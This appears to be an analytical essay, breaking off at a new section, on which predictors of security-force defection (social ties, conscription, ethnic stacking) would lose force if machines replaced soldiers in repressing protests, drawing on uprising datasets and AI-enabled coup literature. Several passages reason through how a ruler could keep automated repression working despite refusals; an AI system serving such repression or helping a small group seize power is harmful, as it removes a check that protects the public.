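# Which predictors of security-force defection would lose force under automated enforcement

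## Defection, its predictors and what automation would replace

Security forces are the army, police, paramilitaries and intelligence services that a government uses to coerce people at home. Defection is their failure to defend the ruler when ordered to. Their choices matter most during mass protest, when ordinary policing has failed to clear the streets and the ruler must either use heavy force or give way. Political scientists who compare such crises have proposed many predictors, which are measurable conditions associated with more or less defection. Examples include whether the soldiers are conscripts, whether they share a religion or home region with the protesters, how well the officers live, and which foreign state supplies the weapons. A predictor need not be a cause. Predictors that are causes act through a pathway, which is a chain of decisions made by particular people, and most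 of the proposed pathways include someone who holds a weapon or commands others who do.

Automated enforcement would remove some of those people. The term means surveillance, crowd control, detention or killing by machines, with few or no people deciding each act. If machines replaced the conscripts sent to face protesters, a predictor that worked only through the conscripts' pity would lose force, meaning that it would no longer affect whether the ruler's orders take effect or whether the ruler survives. The effect on other predictors is harder to judge, because a force of machines still has commanders, technicians and suppliers, and perhaps a patron (a foreign state that sustains the government with arms, money, training, troops or technology). Any of them may have reasons to let the ruler fall. None of the uprisings in the cross-national data faced an automated force, so any answer has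 to rest on reasoning about mechanisms, on partial analogues and on experiments.

### What counts as defection

Defection includes acts as different as a policeman aiming over the heads of a crowd, a private walking home, a regiment changing sides and a general staff removing the president. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) argue in *Disaggregating Defection* that grouping such acts together is part of the reason the evidence on peaceful movements and defection is so mixed. They distinguish shirking, vocal support for the opposition or criticism of the regime, withdrawal of support, desertion, and side-switching. They find that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, criticism and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more likely when the campaign is violent. They attribute this to differences in what security forces stand to lose by repressing, fighting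 or leaving in each kind of campaign. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a dataset that covers both kinds.

Automation would probably reduce some forms of defection more than others, because they depend on different people. Shirking requires someone on the spot whose effort the commander cannot fully see, and desertion requires someone who can leave. A machine may break down or miss, but it does not shirk or desert. Anyone with a rank and an audience, even a general with no infantry, could still criticize publicly or withdraw support. A peaceful movement would therefore probably lose shirking, one of the three forms of defection it is best at producing, sooner than the other two.

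In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018) study whether military leaders defect or repress protests. Like most of the field, they assume that the military can act as a single body and that its leaders have the most say in what it does. It can defect through a loyalty shift or, more drastically, a coup. In a loyalty shift, the military declines to use large-scale force for the ruler but does not take power itself. It may stay in barracks, as the East German and Czechoslovak armies did in 1989, or signal support for the opposition, as Tunisian troops did in 2011 when they climbed out of their armoured vehicles to be photographed with demonstrators. In a coup, officers try to unseat the ruler and seize power, at least temporarily, as Egypt's army did against Hosni Mubarak in 2011. If the military represses instead, it uses organised, large-scale violence against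 the protesters.

Individual soldiers can refuse orders without their military defecting as an institution. In Beijing in June 1989, there were isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit went over, and the army killed hundreds of people. In Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Assad successfully ordered elite units against the protests, and a significant number of troops deserted afterwards. Neither military defected by the institutional measure. A general staff can also abandon a ruler before any private has to decide whether to obey.

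The two levels are still connected, because generals who doubt that their soldiers will shoot have a reason not to give the order. An order that nobody follows could break up the army and bring down the ruler. Replacing the soldiers with machines would remove this worry, but the generals would remain, along with any other worries they had.

### Forty uprisings, 1946 to 2014

The best-known count of institutional responses comes from the same 2018 article, in which Croissant and colleagues study a narrow situation they call the dictator's endgame. A mostly peaceful mass movement demands a change of regime or at least the ruler's resignation. Any attempts to calm it by negotiation have failed. The police and other domestic forces cannot contain it, and the ruler now needs the army.

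To find such cases, they began with NAVCO 2.0, a dataset of major resistance campaigns that ends in 2006 and does not distinguish the military from other security forces. They extended it to 2014 and used other databases, press and scholarly accounts, and expert interviews to determine the military's initial reaction in each case. This gave 79 campaigns that were predominantly nonviolent, aimed at the incumbent regime, and sought a change of regime or leader. They then dropped every campaign that had met less than medium-scale repression, reasoning that a ruler calls in the army only after the civilian forces have failed. Forty cases remained, 32 of them after 1980. The counts below come from their case list.

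| Military's response | Cases | Ruler out within a year | Democracy after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 |

(One passage in the article speaks of fourteen loyalty shifts, but the list has fifteen. The five-year result for Burkina Faso, where the coup came in 2014, was not yet known.)

Militaries defected in 21 of the 40 cases, so a ruler in this position has had roughly even odds of obedience. Twelve of the nineteen rulers whose armies did shoot still lost power within a year, most often under pressure from within the ruling coalition. The Polish army and police put down the shipyard workers in 1970, and Władysław Gomułka's colleagues in the Politburo pushed him out shortly afterwards. In Thailand soldiers fired on crowds in 1973 and again in 1992, and both times the king stepped in and the ruler resigned.

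A crude calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose machines had turned all 21 defections into repression, and those rulers had then fallen at the same rate as the rulers whose armies did repress. About 25 of the 40 would still have lost office within a year, compared with the 31 who actually did. The calculation is certainly wrong in detail. Rulers whose generals deserted them may have been weaker to begin with, which would raise the number. Several repressing armies were also far from united, which would lower it. Venezuela in 1958, for example, counts as repression because parts of a divided military cracked down, but mutinies followed and the president fled once he had lost much of the force. An automated force would presumably not have mutinied, but it would not have solved Gomułka's problem, which was the Politburo.

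The design limits how widely the counts apply. They concern armies, and Croissant and colleagues think it a mistake to treat the military's conduct as representative of the security forces in general. A condition that predicts what generals do may not predict what riot police do. The larger project behind the article, GIGA's *The Dictator's Endgame*, has the same focus. This German research programme, which led to a book in 2024, models the crisis as bargaining over material and political privileges between the dictator, the military leadership and the opposition, and does not include ordinary soldiers as a party.

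The sample of forty is also limited to campaigns that policing had already failed to stop. It leaves out those that the police contained or that informers broke up before anyone marched. Nonviolent mass protest also brought down only 7 percent of the autocratic leaders who lost power between 1950 and 2012, by one count that the 2018 article cites, while coups by soldiers or other insiders brought down a third. Since the 1980s, though, coups have become rarer and exits through protest more common.

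### The claim that machines end the dependence

Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians. That argument was mainly about war. Within a few years, several writers had extended it to domestic repression, arguing more generally that rulers have always depended on human enforcers and that machines would end this dependence. The broader argument relies on more premises than this summary includes, and some are much better supported than others.

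Few would dispute that rulers have so far needed people to carry out coercion. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over institutions that no longer need their labour, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states must staff their security apparatus with people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the same point about dictators in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report on how a small group might use AI to seize control of a state.

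Some rulers have fallen when their troops refused to fire on the public. Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, listed the Soviet coup plotters of 1991, Slobodan Milošević, Mubarak, and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia as leaders who failed to take or keep power for this reason. He traced the refusals to morality, empathy, revulsion, loyalty to a community and fear of punishment. The forty-case data support his general point but complicate his examples. Milošević and Ben Ali lost power through loyalty shifts, which are decisions of the military leadership, and Mubarak through a coup by his own high command. The generals may well have considered that their troops would not shoot. But if they also had reasons of their own, replacing the troops with robots would have solved only part of Mubarak's problem.

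Dependence on enforcers also restrains rulers who never face a refusal. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the security apparatus's ability to decline particular orders, as an organisation or through individual officers, from a more diffuse pressure. A government cannot antagonise its own forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies them, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Heather Roff made a similar argument in a 2016 post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva. She drew on the theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors that leaders last by keeping a "winning coalition" content with money, status and other goods. That coalition includes enforcers. A leader who could oppress cheaply by machine would not need to pay the machines, and could frighten the rest of the coalition instead of rewarding it.

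This part of the argument is plausible but hard to test, because datasets of defection cover only cases in which a ruler called on the forces. They omit cases in which a ruler held back from ordering a massacre for fear that the forces would refuse. If automation removed that fear, the first sign might be more brutal orders, with no change in the share refused.

The argument also depends on machines being able to do the work of security forces. Roff imagined autonomous weapons linked to systems that follow people's movements and online activity and recognise faces, gestures or even intentions. She expected such weapons to spread, through open sale or a black market, to states that could not develop them alone. Forethought's scenarios assume much more capable AI, which surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought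 stresses that this is far beyond the AI of early 2025, but notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. Automation may become dangerous before it can replace everyone in the security forces, however. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and a ruler trying to survive a brief crisis may likewise need only a modest force that is certain to act.

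Governments would have military reasons to buy these machines, apart from any use against protesters. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), commanders who compare human-controlled weapons with faster and potentially cheaper AI systems will conclude that AI should replace the operators, and holding back may come to look irresponsible. A government that acquired such a force to counter a foreign rival could then use it at home.

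Capable machines would also have to obey the ruler in particular. Malinowski supposed that they would, writing that an Assad with drones programmed to kill protest leaders, or to fire on any gathering of more than five people, would have "an army that will never refuse an order, no matter how immoral". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise describes a dictator with a police force and an army of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty, but only if the AI performing the state's key functions is aligned with the dictator's commands. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that AI systems form no power bases of their own and take no stand on conviction "if successfully controlled". Forethought does not expect slavish loyalty by default, because lawmakers and the public will press for systems that put the law first. But it fears that leaders will push harder,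 and describes a hypothetical case in which a military robot learns to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when they conflict.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and denies that the ruler gains at all. It argues that authoritarian states depend on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which an AI agent can only simulate, so AI will make these states less secure in the longer run. AI may indeed only simulate loyalty, but a ruler who wants a square cleared doesn't need devotion if the machine clears it. A stronger reason for doubt is the paper's other point, that the spread of AI has made national borders leaky however powerful the security agency. If a machine acts for whoever holds its controls and someone else takes them, it may stop acting for the ruler very suddenly, without anyone having to persuade it.

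Finally, the case requires that no other group inherit the enforcers' power to refuse, and this is where it has the least support. Roff raised the objection herself: leaders need large bureaucracies, staffed by people who want something in return for their support. She replied that nobody has ever seen a system of oppression without human enforcers, so it may not work like past ones. That is a fair reason for uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that the bureaucracy would stop mattering. Another objection is that terror seldom works for long and people eventually rise up. She answered only that they might or might not, depending on the regime and its resources. A reader who commented on her post made a more modest argument that is easier to defend. If riot-control robots still needed human operators, the ruler would at least need fewer of them, could watch them through digital records, and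 could gather them in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators. The ruler would still depend on enforcers, but on a smaller and better-guarded group.

### Degrees of automation and the four tasks

Much of the disagreement depends on how many people remain, which the word "automated" does not specify. In remote operation, a person at a distance controls the machine and decides each use of force. As Malinowski described the Pentagon's 2012 policy, a drone could train its sights on a target, but a "man in the loop" had to decide whether to fire. Under supervised autonomy, the machine selects and acts while a person watches and can stop it. Full autonomy removes that person, and Human Rights Watch reserved the term "fully autonomous weapons" for those that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention.

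The difference matters for defection because it changes what a person must do to refuse. A remote operator can refuse by doing nothing, as a rifleman can. A supervisor who disapproves must intervene quickly to stop a process that is already running. Anything that makes people hesitate therefore works against the ruler in remote operation but helps the ruler under supervised autonomy. Under full autonomy, the remaining human decisions are made earlier and elsewhere, when people write the rules of engagement, load them and switch the machine on.

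A security force also does several jobs, which are being automated at different rates. It watches people, arrests them, disperses crowds and kills. The automation of watching is well advanced. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites BBC reports from 2025 on British police expanding their use of live facial-recognition vans. If software can pick a wanted face out of a passing crowd in Hampshire, it can do so in any capital, but an officer still has to make the stop.

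Automated killing has also advanced on battlefields. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a UN panel's 2021 report that autonomous drones had tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya, and quotes a Ukrainian commander who said in effect that his side was already running robotic operations with no human intervention. The same review mentions an incentive to use autonomous weapons, which is that they need no remote link for an enemy to jam. This incentive could also apply at home, because mutinous soldiers might have jammers, although protesters rarely do. Neither the Libyan nor the Ukrainian example involved picking out the leaders of a peaceful crowd, which is harder than attacking a column of fighters, but a ruler who cared little about who died would not need that ability.

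Arrest is the hardest task to automate, because a machine must hold a struggling person without killing him and take him somewhere. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 with mass production, but acknowledges that matching people at every physical task would need significant technical progress. That judgement dates from April 2025, and robotics has since advanced quickly enough to make it a poor guide to timing. Dispersal is of intermediate difficulty. A drone can easily release gas from the air, but noticing that a crowd is trying to leave and has no way out is much harder. As of late 2026, the case for full automation is strong for surveillance, real but based on military uses for killing, and still largely dependent on future progress for arrest and the more careful kinds of crowd control.

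Malinowski's examples were about killing and Roff's about tracking and targeting, which makes rulers' dependence on people look closer to ending than it is. A ruler whose machines can only watch and kill must choose between a massacre and sending in people. Massacres hurt a ruler's position with foreign governments and inside the ruling coalition. The commenter on Duck of Minerva argued that robots have no need to shoot in self-defence, so they could rely more on nonlethal force and put down a protest without creating the symbols that bring out a larger one. Such robots would reduce a ruler's dependence on the police more than any number of armed drones. Good surveillance might reduce it even more if it let a small force detain the organisers before a crowd had formed.

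### Four things that can happen to a predictor

If a condition makes human forces more likely to defect, one of four things can happen to it when machines take over part of the work.

A predictor of defection may lose its force under automated enforcement because no person makes the decision it used to influence. For example, if soldiers held fire because they recognised neighbours in the crowd, that recognition cannot affect whether shots are fired once no soldier is looking at the crowd.

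Under automated enforcement, a condition that predicts defection may still sway the remaining personnel but no longer affect the outcome, because the ruler can do without most of them. If clearing a capital takes 10,000 soldiers and the ruler has 12,000, the operation fails when a fifth refuse, since only 9,600 are left. If the same job takes 20 remote operators and the ruler has trained 200, a fifth refusing still leaves 160, and the operation could go ahead even if 180 refused. The ruler's protection comes from this spare capacity. With only 20 operators for 20 consoles, a single refusal would leave a gap, and a small staff of irreplaceable specialists could hold more power over a ruler than a regiment does.

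A predictor may also shift to different people. Where infantrymen once turned against the ruler over unpaid wages, maintenance engineers could do so instead. A researcher who kept recording only soldiers' pay would wrongly conclude that unpaid wages no longer predicted defection. Or a predictor may persist because the same people still make the same choice for the same reasons. For example, a foreign patron may still decide that the ruler has become an embarrassment and stop the supplies.

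Automation can affect a single predictor in several ways at once. Ties between enforcers and protesters might stop leading to defection in the street, start to matter among remote operators, and continue to matter among generals whose children are at the demonstration. The effect also depends on the degree of automation. Remote operation leaves most pathways to defection open and mainly risks making defection less consequential, whereas full autonomy closes pathways.

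It would be convenient to read the answer off the existing statistics, and it is impossible. Let x be a predictor, and let M be the share of enforcement that machines carry out, from 0 to 1. A simple model of the probability of defection is

Pr(defection) = F(a + bx + cM + dxM),

where F turns the sum in brackets into a probability. In this model b is the effect of the predictor on an all-human force, and d is the amount by which automation changes that effect. To say that the predictor would lose force in a fully automated one is to say that b + d is close to zero. But the case list of Croissant and colleagues ends in 2014 and the dataset of Dahl and colleagues in 2013, and M is effectively 0 throughout. The terms with c and d drop out. Every value of d fits the record equally well, and more cases of the same kind would sharpen the estimate of b and tell us nothing further about d.

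We also cannot tell from b which pathway produced it. If armies spare crowds that resemble them, the reason could be that soldiers will not shoot their own kind, that generals fear discipline will collapse if they give the order, or that officers and opposition leaders know each other and can strike a deal. Automated enforcement would remove the first two reasons but not the third. Forty cases are too few to separate these explanations, particularly when, as Croissant and colleagues conclude, the causes of a military's response interact in complex ways and no single factor predicts it perfectly. Recruitment makes the problem harder. A ruler who expects soldiers to side with the crowd will recruit from elsewhere, so the make-up of a force is partly a result of the defection its ruler feared.

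There is some evidence on d, from forces that have handed part of their work to machines, soldiers who kill at a distance, and experiments in which people give orders to a machine or relay them. In each case M is somewhat above zero, but usually for one task at a time and seldom in front of a crowd that might bring down a government.

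## Social ties and conscription

Soldiers sent against a crowd may have neighbours, cousins or fellow believers in it. Political scientists use the term social distance for how little enforcers share with protesters in family, region, ethnicity, religion or class, and they expect a force to defect more readily when this distance is small. Tófalvi (2013), in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, explains this through competing loyalties. A soldier has a vertical loyalty to the superiors who can promote or punish him, horizontal loyalties to other soldiers, and outside ties to family and community. An uprising can bring these into conflict, and a ruler who keeps the army apart from society is trying to keep the vertical loyalty strongest.

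Closeness could restrain a soldier in several ways. He may be afraid of hitting a relative. He may expect people at home to shun him afterwards, whether or not he knew anyone in the crowd. Or he may share the protesters' grievance, because the neglect that brought them into the street also kept his own parents poor. That last mechanism requires no acquaintance with any protester, which matters later. (Reluctance to kill complete strangers is a matter of conscience, and doesn't depend on distance.)

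Protesters can also create a tie on the spot by talking to soldiers, feeding them, hugging them and chanting that they are brothers. *The army and the people are one hand!* (2013), a study of Cairo's Tahrir Square during the 2011 uprising, describes how quickly this can happen. When an army column drove into the square on 28 January, protesters stoned the vehicles, set them on fire with petrol, and dragged soldiers out and beat them. Minutes later the same protesters were chanting pro-army slogans, sharing food with the troops and posing for photographs with them. Some later slept in the tanks' tracks. The study argues that this fraternisation began as an improvised way of avoiding a fight and grew into an emotional claim on the soldiers' loyalty.

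A force can prevent most fraternisation without robots if its weapons work from far enough away. After fraternisation had wrecked army discipline in Paris in 1848, French officers ordered their men to shoot anyone who approached them to fraternise. In Cairo, riot police kept the crowd at a distance with tear gas, shotguns and water cannon, so protesters only occasionally managed to embrace them.

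### What researchers measure instead

Cross-national studies lack direct data on soldiers' family ties, so they use proxies for social ties, most often conscription. They reason that an army that drafts ordinary young men will resemble the public. Grewal (2023), in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, adds that conscripts serve briefly and keep their old friends, while career soldiers chose the job and lose touch with civilians over the years.

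Conscription is a loose proxy for social ties between soldiers and protesters. It is a rule about how people enter the army, and it does not determine how many do, let alone whether a particular unit knows anyone in a particular crowd. In *Drafting restraint*, a study of recruitment and war, Margulies (2024) gives the example of Denmark, where each new cohort of conscripts enlarges an army of about 8,400 by half, yet the state drafts only 6.5 percent of the men in each age group. Denmark is usually coded as having a conscript army, but almost no Danish family has a son in it against his will. For Egypt, by contrast, Tófalvi cites a figure of 12.3 percent of young men affected by military service each year. Margulies prefers the military participation rate, the share of the population in uniform, which comes closer to measuring how many families have someone in the army. It still leaves out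 where the soldiers come from, and a government that drafts every young man in the country can send southerners to clear a square in the north.

### Stacked armies and mixed crowds

Ethnic stacking is a more direct measure of distance. A ruler stacks an army by filling it, or its important posts, with people from his own ethnic group, sect, tribe or region. In the 40 uprisings that Croissant and colleagues counted, 17 rulers had selected their military leaders this way. Of those 17 militaries, 11 (65 percent) repressed the uprising, compared with 8 of the other 23 (35 percent). The difference is large, but if stacking had no effect, chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in nine.

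The composition of the crowd is much less informative. The movement was diverse, and fairly similar in composition to the military, in 19 of the 21 cases where the military defected, but also in 15 of the 19 where it repressed. Croissant and colleagues conclude that diversity is a poor predictor. That is fair, but only six of the forty movements were narrow, so the sample was unlikely to reveal an effect even if there was one. Movements big enough to exhaust the police tend to be broad. A diverse crowd is also only indirect evidence of closeness between soldiers and protesters, because the soldiers on duty may come from the one group that did not protest.

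South Korea offers a better comparison because the same ruler faced two uprisings. Chun Doo-hwan favoured a faction of officers who came almost entirely from his home province of Kyongsang. In May 1980 he sent troops from Kyongsang against protesters in Kwangju, the capital of the rival province of Cholla, and hundreds of people died. In 1987 protests broke out in every region and drew in the urban middle class, and the army did not repress them. The officer corps still favoured men from Kyongsang, but one difference was that the protesters no longer came mainly from another region. In Burma, however, the 1988 movement was just as broad, and the army still shot at protesters.

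Writing on the political-science site Good Authority, Grewal describes a survey of 72 retired senior officers in Tunisia, where the government had long neglected the interior in favour of the coast and where many protests start in the interior. He asked what they would do if ordered to fire on protesters. Officers from the interior were almost twice as likely as those from the coast to say they would side with the protesters. The sample is small and the question hypothetical, but the result matters here because the tie was regional, whereas the literature had looked almost entirely at ethnicity, and because these senior officers' sympathy did not depend on facing protesters in person.

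It is less clear that stacking works through social distance. Croissant and colleagues point out that it also ties officers' survival to the dictator's, which gives them a reason to shoot even at people they like. In the standard example of distance, Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited Sunnis from abroad to keep order among a mostly Shia population, and in 2011 they obeyed. A Belfer Center analysis attributes their obedience more to hierarchy. Bahrain's commanders, many of them from the ruling family, stood to lose their positions under reform, and in such a small country they could watch their subordinates closely and punish disobedience. On that account, the soldiers' sympathies would have mattered little whatever their sect. Tófalvi's statistics weakly support the same conclusion. Among 48 uprisings between 1990 and 2012, the odds of disloyalty were 2.8 times as high in armies with openly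 selected officers as in those with stacked officers, though this result only just meets the loosest conventional threshold for significance. Stacking the rank and file had no significant effect.

In Syria, the Assads filled senior posts with relatives, fellow Alawites and people from their home region, but ordinary soldiers were conscripts from the whole population. In 2011, large numbers of conscripts deserted, while the core of the army stayed loyal.

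### Do conscripts shoot less?

Tófalvi's study is the strongest statistical support for the idea that conscripts make an army unreliable. In her main models, the odds of disloyalty were 25 to 30 times higher for conscript armies than for volunteer ones, but those figures are doubtful. Her percentages imply that about 17 of 30 conscript armies (57 percent) were disloyal, against 6 of 18 volunteer armies (33 percent), which is an odds ratio of roughly 2.6. The tenfold increase comes from adjusting for six other variables with fewer than fifty cases, which makes the estimate very unstable, so the raw difference is more believable.

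A far larger study, *Divided loyalty* (Johnson and Margulies, 2025), found no evidence that conscription makes violence less likely or discourages governments from sending soldiers against protests. It used a database of news events to identify more than 36,000 protest-days in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, and coded whether soldiers responded and how. Johnson and Margulies had expected conscription to have both effects, but governments with conscript armies were more likely to deploy soldiers against protests. A high military participation rate was associated with less violence, but only weakly.

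These two results conflict less than they seem to. Tófalvi counted an army as disloyal if soldiers deserted en masse, even if the generals stayed loyal, while Johnson and Margulies looked at what soldiers did on a given day. Conscription might well produce deserters, as in Syria, without preventing the shooting that they desert over. Very few of the 36,000 protest-days can have been crises in which a ruler's survival depended on the army, and a conscript who will guard a ministry during a fuel protest may still refuse to clear the capital. The protest-day data also cannot distinguish days when soldiers refused the order from days when nobody gave it. The extra deployments may be guard duty, since conscripts are cheap and plentiful and a small professional army would have too few soldiers for it. That is a guess, but in Tunisia in 2011 the army protected vital institutions while the police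 carried out the repression.

The large study makes it hard to keep treating conscription as a dependable restraint on violence, as much of the older literature did, though it doesn't rule out an effect in the rare decisive case.

Grewal's Algerian survey suggests that conscription may affect defection only when another factor is present. He recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements during the Hirak, the peaceful mass movement of 2019 and 2020 that forced out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. After he removed people who failed a question about ranks or gave inconsistent answers, 2,235 current and former military personnel remained. He asked them whether the military would agree or refuse to repress the protesters if ordered. He did not ask what they themselves would do, partly because few people would admit to planning disobedience. Nearly three-quarters expected the military to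 refuse.

Conscripts and volunteers did not differ on this question once Grewal controlled for other factors. But some respondents, chosen at random, first read a reminder of the protesters' chant that the army and the people are brothers. The reminder raised expectations of restraint by about 10 percentage points among conscripts and lowered them by about 8 among volunteers, perhaps because it made the volunteers notice how unlike the protesters they were.

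This evidence is limited. Each experimental group had about 330 people, of whom probably only a hundred or so were conscripts, and an expectation recorded in an online form may not predict a decision in the street. Grewal also suspects that his sample missed the poorest conscripts, who have no internet access and might desert even if protesters didn't chant. Still, the experiment could isolate the effect of words, which observational studies cannot do, and words shifted the conscripts' answers without roses, food or physical contact.

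### Expectations that bring people into the street

Conscription may have its largest effect before any soldier has to choose whether to obey. People deciding whether to protest have to guess what the army will do. They can't see most of what would help them guess, such as the generals' private views, but they know whether the country drafts its young men. Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, argue that activists read conscription as a sign that soldiers will hold fire, and that peaceful campaigns are therefore more likely to start against conscript armies.

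Cebul and Grewal first tested the argument with an online survey experiment during the Hirak, in which they reminded some Algerians that their army consists largely of conscripts. These respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. The reminder also led them to think that officers might want to defend the regime, but that conscripts would identify with the protesters and resist orders to repress them. Cebul and Grewal then extended an existing dataset on conscription to cover 1945 to 2013 and compared it with the start dates of nonviolent campaigns. Conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a campaign would start in a given country and year, after controls for other factors that might affect both recruitment and protest. It was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more success.

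The experiment is good evidence for the belief but weaker evidence for the behaviour. Algerians were already marching every Friday and had seen the army leave them alone, so saying yes to a survey carried little risk. That is different from deciding to start a movement without knowing how the army will respond. The cross-national comparison covers real campaigns, but countries adopt conscription for reasons, such as foreign threats and nation-building, that no set of controls can fully capture. The two kinds of evidence support each other, and I know of no obvious rival explanation for both.

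This pathway could also reconcile the studies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peaceful campaigns start in 2 years out of 100 under volunteer armies and in 4 out of 100 under conscript armies, and that half of all campaigns end in defection under either kind of army. Conscript armies would then defect twice as often over a century, even though conscription did not change how soldiers responded to protesters. A study that compares protest-days, as Johnson and Margulies do, would correctly find no difference between the two kinds of army.

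The expectation doesn't have to be right. In January 2011 a rumour spread in Tunisia that the army had refused an order to fire. Accounts of the period suggest that Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali never gave such an order. But New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution* reports that many in the opposition, and even in the regime, believed the story because it was plausible. Ben Ali had neglected the army and rarely used it against dissent, and its soldiers were conscripts. The activist Yassine Ayari wrote at the time that they were ordinary citizens from working-class districts, chosen by lot to serve for a year, with no training in repression.

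### Ties when machines face the crowd

Full autonomy would remove every social tie that can restrain a soldier at the moment of firing. A machine has no home town where people could shun it, and protesters can't stop it from firing by climbing onto it and hugging it.

Remote operation still relies on a human operator, who has family and friends. In a very large uprising, the operator is likely to know someone in the street. If one citizen in twenty is protesting and an operator has thirty close friends and relatives, the chance that at least one of them is protesting is about 79 percent. This assumes that each person decides independently. Friends tend to protest together, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. An operator with a good camera might even see faces more clearly than a rifleman looking through tear gas.

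An automated force can keep operating after losing a much larger share of its personnel to social ties. In the earlier example, a ruler needs 20 operators and has trained 200. If 79 percent of them had a friend or relative in the crowd and all of those refused, about 43 operators would remain, about twice as many as the job requires. At the same rate of refusal, a ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers and has 12,000 would be left with about 2,600, and the force would collapse. The ruler with the automated force would have to know which operators to put on shift, but a state that can recognise faces in a crowd could probably work that out. It might also promise its operators that the software would spare their relatives, which no general could promise a private with a rifle, though the operators might not believe it.

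Shame would probably weaken too, since an operator's neighbours might not know what he does at work. Fraternisation would lose most of its force once soldiers left the street, though perhaps not all. The chant in Grewal's experiment reached conscripts through a screen, and a slogan protesters aimed at drone operators could reach them the same way.

Shared grievance is the mechanism most likely to survive automation, because it doesn't depend on contact with protesters. A Tunisian general from the country's neglected interior could still share the grievances of protesters there and refuse to send drones against them. Technical staff have loyalties of their own and could also refuse. They might be socially closer to some crowds than infantrymen are, since software engineers have more in common with students and young professionals protesting in the capital than recruits from farms do.

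A small force is easier to fill with people who have few ties to the rest of the population. In a country of ten million ruled by a minority of 5 percent, that minority might have 100,000 men of military age. An army of 100,000 would need all of them, while a force of 2,000 operators, technicians and officers would need one in fifty. The Assads could fill the senior ranks of their army from their own minority but had to draft the lower ranks from the whole population. With enough machines, they could have done without those conscripts. In Tunisia, Grewal thought the army's make-up would protect the young democracy, because a would-be strongman could improve the officers' pay and influence but could not easily make the coastal regions, whose votes he needed, send their sons to serve. Machines would remove that obstacle because he would need very few recruits.

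Rulers who already recruit outsiders would gain the least from automation. Bahrain's monarchy had a force with few ties to the protesters in 2011, so replacing it with machines would have removed little restraint. Foreign recruits do bring other problems, including mutiny. Automating much police work would also make little difference, because police regularly agree to repress protests even where the army won't. In Algeria, they arrested hundreds of people during the Hirak while the soldiers stayed out of it. Automation would help most where rulers have no loyal minority to draw on and depend on a broadly recruited army, as Bouteflika did in Algeria. It would give them a force with few ties to protesters, much like Bahrain's.

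Ties between protesters and the people who do the shooting would probably lose nearly all their force under full autonomy, and much of it under remote operation if the ruler has spare operators. Ties between protesters and commanders would persist until the ruler replaced the commanders. Stacking could become a more important predictor of loyalty, because each of the few remaining people would matter more and because the stacked officers' stake in the regime does not depend on whether people or machines do the shooting. These predictions are inferred from mechanisms. The Korean and Tunisian evidence supports the premise that ties matter, but no study has yet observed operators deciding whether to fire on a crowd that includes their friends.

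### Conscription when machines face the crowd

Automation would remove less restraint by replacing conscripts than by cutting other social ties. If Johnson and Margulies are right, conscripts don't shoot less on an ordinary protest-day, and the restraint lost by replacing them with machines would be mostly imagined. Any effect that conscription does have in a decisive crisis would disappear like those of the other street-level ties, and probably sooner, because a ruler would replace conscripts first. Short-service draftees are poor candidates for skilled technical posts, so a ruler with a choice would not have them operate the machines.

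The effect on activists' expectations is better supported, and automation would reduce it too if people could see the change. The Algerians in Cebul and Grewal's experiment expected restraint from the conscripts in spite of the officers. Automation would replace the conscripts but keep the officers, so reminding people who serves in the army would no longer reassure them, and some campaigns that would have started against conscripts would not start. If machines were as discouraging as a volunteer army, the doubling that Cebul and Grewal found would disappear. Machines could easily be more discouraging than that, since even volunteers sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe the implicit threat of protest as a check that forces governments to respond to the public. If campaigns did not start, that check could fail without any shooting or any refusals to count.

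This pathway depends on belief, so its strength would vary with what people thought the machines could do. Even a ruler with a few unreliable robots would have good reason to display them publicly. Cebul and Grewal describe conscription as a trade-off in which rulers gain strength against foreign enemies but lose the ability to repress at home. A ruler who could use machines for domestic repression could keep conscripts for defending the border and avoid much of that trade-off, although the conscripts would still be a large armed force that might turn on him.

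If a ruler hid his automated forces, protesters would be in greater danger. Activists would still see a conscript army and expect it to hold its fire, as Tunisians did in 2011, and would learn only after the crowds had gathered that the ruler was sending machines instead.

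## Individual conscience

Conscience here means reluctance to harm people one thinks have done nothing to deserve it. It can lead a soldier to refuse to shoot at a crowd, but so can a tie to someone in the crowd, fear of a later trial, or a guess that the ruler is about to lose. A soldier is acting on conscience if he would still refuse when he knew no one in the crowd, was guaranteed a pardon, and was certain the ruler would survive.

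A soldier who refuses to shoot people he considers undeserving of it might shoot without hesitation at people he believes are armed or in the pay of a hostile country. Whether his conscience stops him therefore depends on what his superiors tell him about the crowd as well as on how the crowd behaves.

### Why conscience is hard to observe

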